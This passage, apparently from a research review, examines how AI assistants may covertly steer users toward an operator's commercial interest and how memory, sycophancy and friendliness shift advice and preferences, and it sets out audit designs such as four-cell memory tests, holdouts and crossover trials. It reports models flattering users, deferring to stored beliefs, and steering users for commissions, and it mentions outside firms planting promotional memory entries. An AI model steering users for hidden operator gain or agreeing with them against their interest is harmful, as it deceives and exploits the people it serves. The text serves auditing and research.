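Reports of steering are still useful when an auditor can compare groups. In the e-book chat with open persuasion, only 22% of people reported steering, but those who did identified the promoted books correctly 80% of the time. When the persuasion was hidden, 15% reported steering. The published scores imply that about 10% also reported it when the chat merely listed sponsored books first, and they were right much less often. A single complaint therefore proves little, and a company that hides its steering well may receive hardly more complaints than one that doesn't persuade at all.

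Whether people regret a choice, like whether they endorse it, depends on what they know. The e-book readers who had seen labels throughout were as likely to change their minds after the full explanation as those who had not, so they evidently learned something from it that they had not learned from the labels. Some may have given up the book because they disliked it on reflection, and others because they resented being tricked.

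### One session with a model under orders

In all the steering experiments, the researchers told the model what to promote. The experiments therefore measured how well steering works, and can't show how often deployed assistants try to steer people. The paired tests without human participants come closer to showing this, although most of them also relied on instructions.

The settings differ from daily life in ways that could bias the results in either direction. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up books elsewhere, and the task took about 11 minutes. The supplements and funds in the Google studies did not exist, so people had no past experience or favourite brand to guide them. Real buyers can check reviews, ask a friend or wait a week. But a real operator could also match its promotions to each user's tastes, which the e-book software ignored when it picked its sponsors.

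The participants also had no history with the assistant. After months of use, people might check its advice less because it had usually been good, or they might grow suspicious because they had often caught it favouring one airline. A single session can't show which is more likely, or whether a 10-point shift in opinion lasts for several days. Only studies that bring the same people back can answer those questions.

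## How does stored memory change the advice?

A long-running assistant, unlike the models in most of those experiments, gives advice with access to months of the user's history. That history can change the advice even when the operator has nothing to gain, so an auditor who finds that memory changed a recommendation still has to work out why.

### From an old chat to a new answer

The model keeps nothing between conversations. An assistant's memory is mostly ordinary text stored outside the model, and a fact from an old chat goes through four steps before it reaches a new answer.

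1. Writing. Software, usually a language model, picks facts out of a conversation, either because the user asked it to or because it rated them as useful.
2. Summarising. A background process merges and updates what is stored. In an example from OpenAI, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.
3. Selecting. Some assistants supply every entry with every request. Others supply only entries whose meaning is close enough to the request, or have a second model choose.
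4. Inserting. The assistant places the selected entries in the hidden text ahead of the user's request, often as a list of plain statements such as "The user is vegetarian".

The model therefore often reads the user's history right beside the operator's instructions.

Users rarely decide what goes into an assistant's memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an ACM Web Conference paper, Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT records of 80 volunteers. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked to remember anything. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed a few unusual ones. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found nearly the same share, 95%, among 7,051 memory updates.

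About half of the entries that Dash and colleagues studied recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a desire or preference. A model that compared them with the user's messages and earlier memories rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased. Others were guesses, as when one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is probably right but isn't what the user said.

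Users also can't see everything that an assistant has stored. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with about 83 personal facts each and had them chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers then deleted the chats and asked about each fact. On average, the assistants revealed 21 percentage points more of the facts than their memory pages showed. After the researchers also deleted the memories and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still disclosed the fact in 27% of its answers to direct questions, while Gemini never did. These results come from free accounts in June and July 2026, and companies change their memory systems often.

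### One reply, three explanations

Suppose a user asks whether to buy a $180 protection plan for a new laptop. The assistant's memory shows that the user has broken two laptops in three years and believes extended warranties are always worth the money. The operator earns a commission on the plan. The assistant recommends the plan and mentions the broken laptops.

That reply could be useful tailoring, since the plan is a better deal for someone who breaks laptops. The model could also be going along with what the user already believes about warranties. Or it could be using the user's history for the operator's benefit, because it has instructions to sell plans and the broken laptops make a good sales argument. The wording could be identical in all three cases, and more than one explanation could be true.

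Repair prices would help show whether the plan suits this user. But to find out what produced the recommendation, a tester has to change the memory and the commission separately.

### When a model agrees with what it remembers

Memory can distort advice even when no commission is involved. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two such problems. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life inappropriately affects an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to a stored belief when the question calls for an objective answer. In one example of a bad reply, the model recommends mounted animals for a lodge because the user believes taxidermy is honourable.

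The benchmark has 500 cases, each with one request and between 4 and 16 memories. Of these, 200 test for leakage and 200 for sycophancy. In the other 100, a good answer depends on the memories, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring them. A language model graded the replies.

Each model answered each leakage and sycophancy case three times, and the headline figures count a case as failed if any of the three replies was bad. By that standard, the median model failed 53% of the leakage cases and 98% of the sycophancy cases. The table gives single-reply results, which are closer to what a user would experience.

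| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failed to make full use of helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 36% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 76% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 95.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 99% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 28% | 87% | 16.5% |

Even the single-reply rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and requests that made models fail, and kept the most effective ones. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table. The grader was somewhat strict about leakage. In a sample of 52 replies, a person accepted about a third of those the grader had failed.

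The controls give better evidence that memory was responsible. When the researchers replaced the memories in 50 cases with memories from other cases, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. Some of those failures may be grading errors, because the grader was shown the stored belief even when the model wasn't. The rest presumably reflect a general tendency to agree with users, which memory makes much stronger.

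Filtering out memories that did not closely resemble the request cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% at the strictest setting, but it also raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. Having a second model choose the relevant memories reduced leakage but hardly affected sycophancy, probably because the memories that cause sycophancy are often relevant. If the user asks about warranties, for example, a stored belief about warranties would pass the filter.

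### When memory changes what an agent does

An agent that acts for the user also has to choose settings, such as how thoroughly to check a file or which class of seat to search for. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant memories affect those choices. They wrote 105 workplace tasks and paired them with memories from the user's private life that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. In one task, the user asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent has a memory that the user likes to skim novels. The agent should choose "comprehensive" checks, but the memory may lead it to choose "quick" ones.

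Each of eight models did every task with no added memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that showed the trait. The researchers then counted how many of the important settings were worse than in the run without added memories. Across the models, 5% to 12% were worse with neutral memories, and 38% to 83% were worse with memories that showed the trait. The share rose from 7% to 50% for GPT-5.4 and from 5% to 83% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

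This was also a worst-case test, since the researchers had repeatedly revised the tasks and memories to make the effect as large as possible. Some memories shared words with the settings, so the researchers also gave each task memories written for another task, with the same trait but no shared words. With these memories, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

Summarising can make the problem worse. Dabas and colleagues also had simulated users reveal the traits in casual conversation and had three widely used memory programs select what to store. The programs often dropped the context, turning a remark about one part of life into a general rule. Nothing in the stored memory then indicated that the rule didn't apply to the task. The share of worsened settings was still 35% to 41% for GPT-5.4 and over 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

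A shopping agent could go wrong in the same way. If a user once complained about slow restaurant service, the agent might search fewer shops, which would benefit the merchants that appear first. The user would see the product and the price but not the search settings. Nobody would have intended to favour those merchants, but it could look like steering to an auditor.

### A test with four cells

The simple paired test changes only the operator's interest. To measure what memory contributes, a tester also runs both versions with the memory present and with it empty, which gives four cells. Suppose a travel assistant recommends one particular airline at these rates:

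| | No commission | Commission | Effect of the commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory empty | 30% | 44% | 14 pp |
| Memory present | 33% | 62% | 29 pp |
| Effect of memory | 3 pp | 18 pp | 15 pp |

Without a commission, the memory raises recommendations of this airline by 3 points. That is the combined result of tailoring and agreement, since the operator has nothing to gain. With the memory present, the commission raises them by 29 points, which the user's interests can't explain. The last figure is the difference between the two effects of the commission:

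$$(62 - 33) - (44 - 30) = 15 \text{ pp}$$

So the commission has about twice as much influence when the assistant has stored memory of the user. A tester who used only new accounts would have found the 14 points and missed the other 15. Comparing only the two commission cells would have led a tester to attribute 18 points to the operator's use of memory, although 3 of them appear without a commission.

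The estimate is less precise than in a simple paired test because it combines the random errors of four rates. With 400 replies in each cell, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Narrowing it to 2 points on either side of the estimate would take about 8,800 replies per cell. As in the paired test, the tester should use many different requests, but this test also needs memories from many people.

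The extra effect can also be negative. A model with a stored memory that money is tight may be less likely to follow an instruction to sell the expensive ticket, as GPT-5.4-mini was when customers mentioned money worries in the operator-goal experiments. A rate already near 100% can also hide the effect, so a tester should report all four rates, not just the final difference.

The tester can separate tailoring from agreement by leaving out the commission and writing memories that differ in one entry. In the laptop example, one version would include the broken laptops and another would include the belief about warranties. If the belief alone makes the assistant recommend the plan more often, the model is agreeing with the user, because believing in a warranty doesn't make it worth more.

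The operator can test all four combinations of commission and memory. An outsider can't switch the commission on or off but can vary the memory. In ChatGPT, for example, a user can start a temporary chat and choose "Unpersonalized", which, according to OpenAI, leaves out existing memories and custom instructions. This is a better way to test without memory than deleting it, because Jarin and colleagues recovered so much after deletion.

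### Another person's memory, and one entry less

Emptying the memory removes information about the user, but it also shortens the model's input and leaves the model no person to write for. A tester can check whether these other differences matter by also running the test with other people's memories. Suppose the commission's effect averages 16 points with the memories of 20 randomly chosen strangers, compared with 14 when the memory is empty and 29 with the user's own. Then having any memory accounts for only 2 of the extra 15 points, and the other 13 depend on what the assistant knows about this user. The tester needs several strangers because one of them might share the trait that matters. In the tool experiment, memories written for another task still had a large effect when they showed the same trait.

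To find out which facts matter, the tester can remove one entry at a time and repeat the runs with and without the commission. If removing the entry about a missed funeral cuts the commission's effect from 29 points to 18, the assistant was probably using that entry to sell the ticket. But with 30 entries, one or two will seem to matter by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so the tester should retest any that stand out.

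Removing single entries can also miss the cause when several entries carry the same information. If the memory also records that the user worries about cancellations, removing only the funeral entry may not change the advice. Dabas and colleagues found something similar when they varied the share of memories that showed impatience. Gemini 3.1 Pro worsened 88% of the important settings when a quarter of the memories showed impatience, and 89% when all did. Removing related entries together is therefore safer.

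It is also hard to remove a fact completely from a real account. OpenAI tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to check their files and connected apps. An operator can avoid this problem by working on a copy of the memory.

An entry that biases the advice can come from a third party as well as from the operator or the user. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that outside companies were trying to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories.

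### What replaying today's request misses

All these tests take the memory as given. But the assistant's earlier advice may have helped to create it.

Suppose that in March a user has no favourite airline. Over the next nine months, an assistant that earns commission from one airline keeps recommending it. The user takes six flights with that airline, and the assistant's memory gains the entry "prefers this airline". In December, a tester replays the user's latest request and finds that the assistant recommends the airline 71% of the time with the commission and 69% without it. The stored preference now leads the assistant to favour the airline even without the commission. Both versions use the same memory, so the 2-point difference doesn't show that the commission was harmless.

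Emptying the memory doesn't solve this. The rate might fall to 30%, but it would also fall if the user had come to like the airline independently.

Dash and colleagues suggest that existing memories may influence new ones. They measured how many of the words in each memory entry also appeared in the user's messages and earlier memories. The overlap was 70% when they looked only at the current conversation, and 84% when they added memories from previous conversations. However, people who keep returning to the same subject would produce the same pattern.

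Saving dated copies of the memory, or snapshots, would help, especially if the operator also keeps the model version, the instructions and the offers available that day. The tester could run December's request with March's memory and no commission. If the assistant then recommends the airline 34% of the time instead of 69%, changes in the memory since March account for the 35-point difference.

The snapshots would also show roughly when the entry about the airline appeared. The tester could then replay the requests made just before that, using the memory from that time, with and without the commission. If the commission strongly affected the advice in April and the airline preference appeared in May, steering is a plausible cause of the preference.

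An operator could go further and start two copies of the assistant from the March snapshot, one with the commission and one without. Both would talk to the same simulated user for the equivalent of nine months and write their own memories. If only the copy with the commission recorded a preference for the airline, either the commission or chance caused the difference. As in the recommender simulations, though, whoever designs the simulated user decides how easily six pleasant flights turn into a preference.

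Snapshots of a real user's memory can't rule out ordinary reasons for the change; for example, the airline may have opened a direct route to the city where the user's parents live. But without snapshots, a tester can't establish what the memory contained before the advice began. OpenAI says some users have version history for saved memories. Its newer system continually updates a broader summary, so unless someone saves copies, earlier versions may be gone by the time anyone suspects a problem.

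## What have studies lasting days to months found?

Replaying a request with an older memory shows how an assistant's advice has changed, but not how its user has changed. Several research teams have followed the same people through days or weeks of conversations with a chatbot, and one followed up with its participants after a year. Most of the teams found that people changed, usually by small amounts.

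### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One started afresh every day. Another received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, which is a simple form of memory. The third received a profile based on a long survey about the person's life, values and habits. Just under 10% of those who finished the first session dropped out before the fifth, at similar rates in all three groups.

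The researchers preregistered some outcomes, which means they recorded them and the planned analysis before collecting the data. The other results are exploratory. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance, and they corrected for this only in the preregistered comparisons.

| Outcome | Status | Change with repeated sessions | Difference between versions |
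|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | Rose | None detected |
| How deep the conversation felt | Preregistered | Rose | None detected |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | Preregistered | Tested once | None detected |
| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | Preregistered | Tested before and after | None detected |
| Comfort asking human experts | Preregistered | Tested before and after | Higher with the survey profile |
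| Regret about sharing information | Preregistered | Tested once | None detected |
| Willingness to act on the day's advice | Exploratory | Rose | Lower at first in both personalised groups |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | Exploratory | Tested once | Higher with memory |
| Personal details shared in the chat | Exploratory | Rose | Rose faster with memory |

Most of the changes appeared in every group. On seven-point scales, closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five sessions, and willingness to act on the advice rose by about 0.3 in the group without personalisation. The two personalised groups began 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on willingness. The memory version's instructions to personalise replies may have put people off from the first day. Memory itself can't explain the gap, because there were no earlier sessions to draw on.

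To test reliance, the researchers asked participants to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and let them consult an assistant that made some physically impossible suggestions. People who had used the memory version accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average, but no more impossible ones. They may have become more willing to accept help without becoming less critical of it.

More worryingly, after five days, people in the memory group and the group without personalisation felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had at the start. Those in the survey group remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. Their advantage over the group without personalisation was clear only for experts (d = 0.29), and the team had changed its preregistered analysis of this outcome.

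The study had no group without a chatbot, so the drop might have come simply from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day experiment run with OpenAI. The team is different from the one that studied dark patterns in chatbot replies. Participants used ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use either text or one of two voices.

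Before and after the month, participants said whom they would choose to talk to in seven situations. The analysis focuses on one of these, "venting/talking about personal issues". Participants could tick one or more of a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference, so the percentages for AI and humans add up to more than 100.

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, before and after | Chose a human, before and after |
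|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. That fairly describes the contrast with the non-personal group, but the open-ended group also moved toward AI by 9.5 percentage points. The researchers classified only about 10% of that group's conversations as emotional support, so everyday use may be enough to produce some of the shift. The open-ended group's move away from humans was too small to distinguish from the non-personal group's.

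People whose ChatGPT more often validated their feelings were more likely to choose AI at the end. This correlation may not be causal, since people who confide more give a chatbot more feelings to validate.

The final analysis included 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. Many of the rest had skipped daily tasks or surveys. Those who kept chatting for a month probably liked it more than those who stopped, which would exaggerate the overall rise in preference for AI. Dropout should affect the comparison between topics less, unless people's reasons for quitting differed by topic.

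In two experiments in the same paper, people talked to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. The effect appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

### Flattery and friendliness over several weeks

Those experiments varied the topic or the partner. Two others varied how the assistant behaved, which brings them closer to what an operator controls.

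In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal decisions in 12 sessions over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be larger than in ordinary use.

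People usually preferred to take such questions to friends and family. That preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group using the sycophantic chatbot than in the group using the neutral one (d = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory. The sycophantic group didn't spend less time with other people.

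Attrition was 15.7% in the chatbot groups and 10% in the group without a chatbot. The chatbots kept no memory between sessions, so people's growing sense that the chatbot understood them did not depend on it remembering earlier sessions.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. An operator that released the version most users chose would therefore release the one that weakened users' preference for advice from friends.

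Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied friendliness more precisely. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to change its behaviour, to create five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. These ranged from cold and formal to strongly "relationship-seeking", with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version, to emotional or political topics, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Participants talked to their assigned chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

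At the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Yet over the month, the relationship-seeking versions left people about 6 points sadder when the weekly conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. In a companion experiment with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on interest in AI companionship a month later.

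Moderate friendliness had the strongest effects, and the most extreme version put people off. Relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on emotional or social health, and it didn't make the chatbot seem more helpful.

Memory had little effect on most outcomes, even though participants clearly noticed it. This result agrees with *Tailored to you*, but neither study shows that stored memory is harmless in a shopping assistant, which could use it to sell something.

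Anyone who monitors an assistant only by its ratings could miss the split between liking and wanting. People may rate the assistant lower each week while becoming more attached to it, and an operator that earns money from continued use would still benefit.

### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done, whereas participants in the studies so far rated what they would do. The study had 2,302 participants in the UK, and the advice came from a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships. Later, 75% reported following the advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* reports that the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, and that the share was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. The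 study found no lasting benefit to well-being compared with casual conversation.

The 75% is self-reported and may include people whose decisions the advice didn't change. For example, someone who already plans to apply for a job and is told to apply can truthfully say that they followed the advice. Still, many people would apparently be willing to act on an assistant's bad advice.

Repeated conversations can also have unintended effects. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analysed the transcripts of a ten-day programme meant to help people settle on a career. Participants spent four days reflecting on their plans, either by talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly the same questions in writing. In the larger of two studies, which 224 of 277 recruits completed, the chatbot group ended slightly less committed to its plans and more doubtful.

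The chatbot was instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. Praise had no detectable link to the outcome, but the people whom the chatbot pressed most often for a decision ended with the most doubt. The pressing may have caused the doubt, or the chatbot may have pressed hesitant people more often.

### What remained after a year

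*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) has the longest follow-up. In a 2024 experiment, 89 people used an assigned AI assistant for at least 10 minutes a day over five weeks, for social and emotional purposes such as managing stress. Another 60 kept to their usual habits. A year later, 114 of the 149 (76.5%) answered another survey.

The two groups no longer differed detectably in loneliness, dependence on AI, attitudes toward AI, or problematic use (use that people find hard to control and that disrupts their lives). But the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the 95% confidence interval for each difference extends almost 0.4 standard deviations either way, and the study could easily have missed a small lasting effect. The people who didn't return were also more impulsive on average and more likely to have reported a mental-health condition, so the follow-up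 may have lost some of those most at risk.

Stronger motivation to use AI in 2024 predicted more problematic use a year later, mostly through turning to AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties. The finding is observational, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the middle of the problematic-use scale.

The 2024 experiment could not control what either group did during the following year. Using other AI outside a study can matter even when the study is shorter. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), 110 regular users of AI companions talked to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of the chatbot were converging on their views of their own companions. In *Tailored to you*, participants reported their other AI use, and accounting for it barely changed the results.

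Dropout rates are hard to compare because the studies count from different points. *Tailored to you* counted from the end of the first session, while the 39% in the ChatGPT experiment includes people who enrolled but never completed the first survey. Losses can be large even without such strict criteria. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial with 486 students, 65.8% completed all four surveys.

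### No published trial of a hidden operator interest

None of these repeated-session studies varied whether an operator stood to gain from the advice. A December 2026 search of arXiv, an online archive where much AI research first appears, found no trial that randomly assigned people to an assistant with or without a hidden operator interest and followed them for several weeks. The search may have missed such a trial, and companies may have run some without publishing them.

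The search did find studies of hidden interests in single sessions, including Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment and Shen and colleagues' work on everyday questions. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants rated an assistant's advice, learned what the assistant had been trying to achieve, and rated the same advice again. This is a useful way to measure whether people endorse an influence once they know about it, but the study covered only one conversation.

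*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulated a shopping assistant that avoided asking about a feature on which a sponsor's rival was better. The study used invented shoppers and explicitly makes no claim about choices over time. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) offers only a theoretical argument that advertising inside an assistant could work by changing how a user's preferences develop.

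Other long trials have had different aims. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), for example, reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot with 81 people. The trial varied the chatbot's features but not whether anyone had a stake in its advice. The table includes the e-book experiment for contrast.

| Study | Duration | What differed between groups | Outcome | Result | Operator's interest varied? |
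|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tailored to you* | 5 days | Memory, survey profile or neither | Closeness, reliance, comfort with advisers | Most changes appeared in every group | No |
| Career trial analysed by Nepal and colleagues | 10 days, then 1 month | Chatbot or written questions | Commitment to career plans | Slightly less commitment and more doubt with the chatbot | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Preference for advice from close others over AI | 0.37 points weaker with sycophantic than neutral | No |
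| Shi, Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Topic; text or voice | Preferred partner for personal issues | Choice of AI: +11.6 pp with personal topics, −1.2 pp with non-personal | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Friendliness, topic, memory | Liking, attachment, interest in AI companionship | Friendly versions lost appeal but raised attachment and interest | No |
| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation, then 2 weeks | Advice or casual conversation | Following advice, well-being | 75% reported following it; no lasting benefit | No |
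| Suh and colleagues | 5 weeks, then 1 year | Assigned AI use or usual habits | Problematic use, dependence, loneliness | No detectable difference after a year | No |
| Salvi and colleagues | One session | Search or chat; persuasion or none | Choice of a sponsored book | 61.2% with persuasion, 26.8% in a neutral chat | Yes |

### Why a shift from exposure isn't yet steering

OpenAI plausibly gains when people come to prefer talking to ChatGPT about personal problems, because they will use it more and tell it more. The shift in the 28-day experiment therefore counts as an operator-favoured outcome, but that doesn't make it covert steering if the users' own interests explain it.

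Users' own interests may explain much of this shift. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for a month learns that it is available at any hour and won't repeat what they say to people they know. Coming to prefer it can be a reasonable response to that experience. The shift may still be bad for them if they see less of their friends, but neither the shift nor the harm establishes steering. In the career trial, people ended up more doubtful although nobody stood to gain from their doubt.

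The studies lack a comparison between two groups that use assistants equally, where the assistants differ only in whether they were trained to serve the operator's interest. Suppose one group spends a month with a chatbot trained with a reward for keeping people talking, and another spends a month with the same chatbot trained without that reward. If preference for AI rises by 12 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the reward accounts for 8 points of the rise, whereas if it rises by 12 in both, the reward accounts for none.

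The experiments on flattery and friendliness show that specific behaviours can shift what people want. An operator might keep such behaviours because they are profitable, but it might also make its assistant friendly because users ask for that. The users' answers alone aren't enough to tell which reason applied.

An assistant can also use exposure to steer a user, as with the airline it kept recommending for the commission. Familiarity would explain why the user came to prefer that airline, but the commission would explain why the assistant made the user familiar with it rather than another.

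## How can a shift that takes months be measured?

To find out whether a commission has changed what users want, researchers have to separate two effects that look the same in sales records. An assistant can tilt many choices slightly without changing the user's tastes, and this effect ends when the operator removes the commission. Months of tilted advice can also cause a preference shift, which remains after the advice becomes neutral. Anyone who controls the assistant can measure the tilt fairly easily, but measuring the shift takes a longer study and a more careful design.

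### Four extra choices in half a year

Suppose a user makes five choices a week through the assistant, and half of them would go to paying merchants without any steering. Over 26 weeks, that is 65 choices out of 130. If the assistant raises the share by 3 percentage points, the expected number rises by about four, to 69. Chance alone moves one user's count up or down by about six:

$$\sqrt{130 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 5.7$$

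Only data pooled across users can reveal four extra choices, and users' counts differ because of habit as well as chance. If users' normal shares have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard deviation of the counts is about 20 instead of 6. A study would then need about 420 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the tilt over 26 weeks.

With more people, the study can be much shorter. A week would be enough with about 1,200 users in each group. An operator with millions of users could therefore measure the tilt almost at once, but a week is too short to show whether anyone's tastes are changing.

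### Keeping some users on a neutral version

The simplest long study is a holdout. The operator picks a random 1% of users, keeps them for months on a version of the assistant that has no information about commissions, and compares their choices with everyone else's. The difference includes every effect of commissions over that time, whether they sway individual choices, change users' tastes or drive users away.

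The neutral group is needed because some changes happen whichever version people use, as in the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues.

Large companies already have the means to run such a test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. At least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three months or more.

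The experts mostly agreed that short tests get the direction of an effect right. In an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But one of the exceptions the experts named closely resembles steering. Games that push players hard to spend can raise revenue at first and lose it later as players leave. Facebook saw a similar reversal when it switched off some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

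These comparisons measure visits, viewing time and revenue, so they don't show whether preferences change in the same way over time. A holdout also can't show how much of the difference would remain if the commission ended. The difference could widen because a preference is growing, but an airline's summer sale could widen it just as much.

Many holdout groups also miss more than the change being studied. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a nine-year experiment on advertising that used Facebook's holdout group. Facebook also kept that group out of all its other experiments, to measure their combined effect. If an assistant's holdout group missed every new feature as well as the commission, nobody could tell which of these had changed the other users.

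### Tossing a coin at every decision

A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns each person to a condition many times. Each time a user asks for a recommendation, software randomly gives the model the commission information or withholds it, then records what the user chooses. Health researchers use this design to test phone messages. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, for which a four-month trial could randomise each person over 100 times.

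Because every user supplies both kinds of decision, differences between people's habits largely cancel out. Detecting the 3-point tilt takes about 8,700 decisions. If the tilt is similar for everyone, 67 users are enough, since they would make that many decisions in 26 weeks. A trial with two fixed groups would need 840 people. The trial can also show whether the tilt grows or shrinks over time, or is stronger for some kinds of purchase.

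A micro-randomised trial can't easily show a preference shift, because everyone receives about the same amount of steering. After 26 weeks, each user has had 65 steered recommendations, give or take six, so there are no unsteered users to compare them with. If all the users gradually come to like the paying airline, they will choose it more often after both steered and neutral advice, and the difference between the two will stay at 3 points. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing designs for digital health programmes, accordingly recommends micro-randomised trials for short-term effects, such as whether a prompt stops someone from smoking in the next three hours, and a different design for the effects of weeks or months of treatment.

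Such trials can last a year, as did HeartSteps II, which encouraged overweight adults to walk more. But *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, a later analysis of its data, used only ten participants, partly because participants had to have less than 40% of their key measurements missing.

### Switching users between versions

Researchers can also switch each user only once. Half the users start with the commission-earning assistant and move to the neutral one after three months, while the other half do the reverse. Suppose the commission raises one airline's share of bookings from 30% to 38%, and half of that gain persists for the three months after users move to the neutral assistant. The first group's share would then fall to 34% rather than 30%. A third group that uses the neutral assistant throughout makes this lingering effect easier to see.

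| Group | First three months | Next three months |
|---|---|---|
| Steered, then neutral | 38% | 34% |
| Neutral, then steered | 30% | 38% |
| Neutral throughout | 30% | 30% |

Averaging the changes in the first two groups would give an estimated effect of 6 points, although the commission adds 8 while it is active. Carry-over causes the error. Researchers who want to measure only the tilt usually wait for the carry-over to fade, but this won't help if the users' tastes have changed for good.

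The carry-over is the result that matters for detecting a preference shift. In the second three months, users who had been steered chose the airline 4 percentage points more often than users who never had been, even though both groups were now using the same assistant. This comparison requires the third group, because without it the researcher would have to compare 34% in one season with 30% in another.

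### How Google measured what users had learned

Google used the same idea to study advertisements on its search pages. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, wanted to know how people learn to ignore advertisements or to pay more attention to them. They couldn't simply watch the difference between two groups grow. The slow effects were often much smaller than the immediate ones, and a seasonal change or a software update could shift the immediate effect by enough to hide them. Attempts to correct for this with statistical models failed, so they changed the design:

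1. Before the test, both groups see the same advertisements, which checks that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees more advertisements, say, or a different selection. People stay in the same group throughout.
3. Afterwards, both groups see the same advertisements again. Any difference in how often they click must now come from what they saw earlier.

This method gives a result only at the end, so Google added another comparison group, which it redrew at random every day from users who normally saw the standard advertisements. That day, the redrawn group saw the same altered advertisements as the long-exposed group but had a different history. By comparing the two groups, Google could measure users' learning as it happened.

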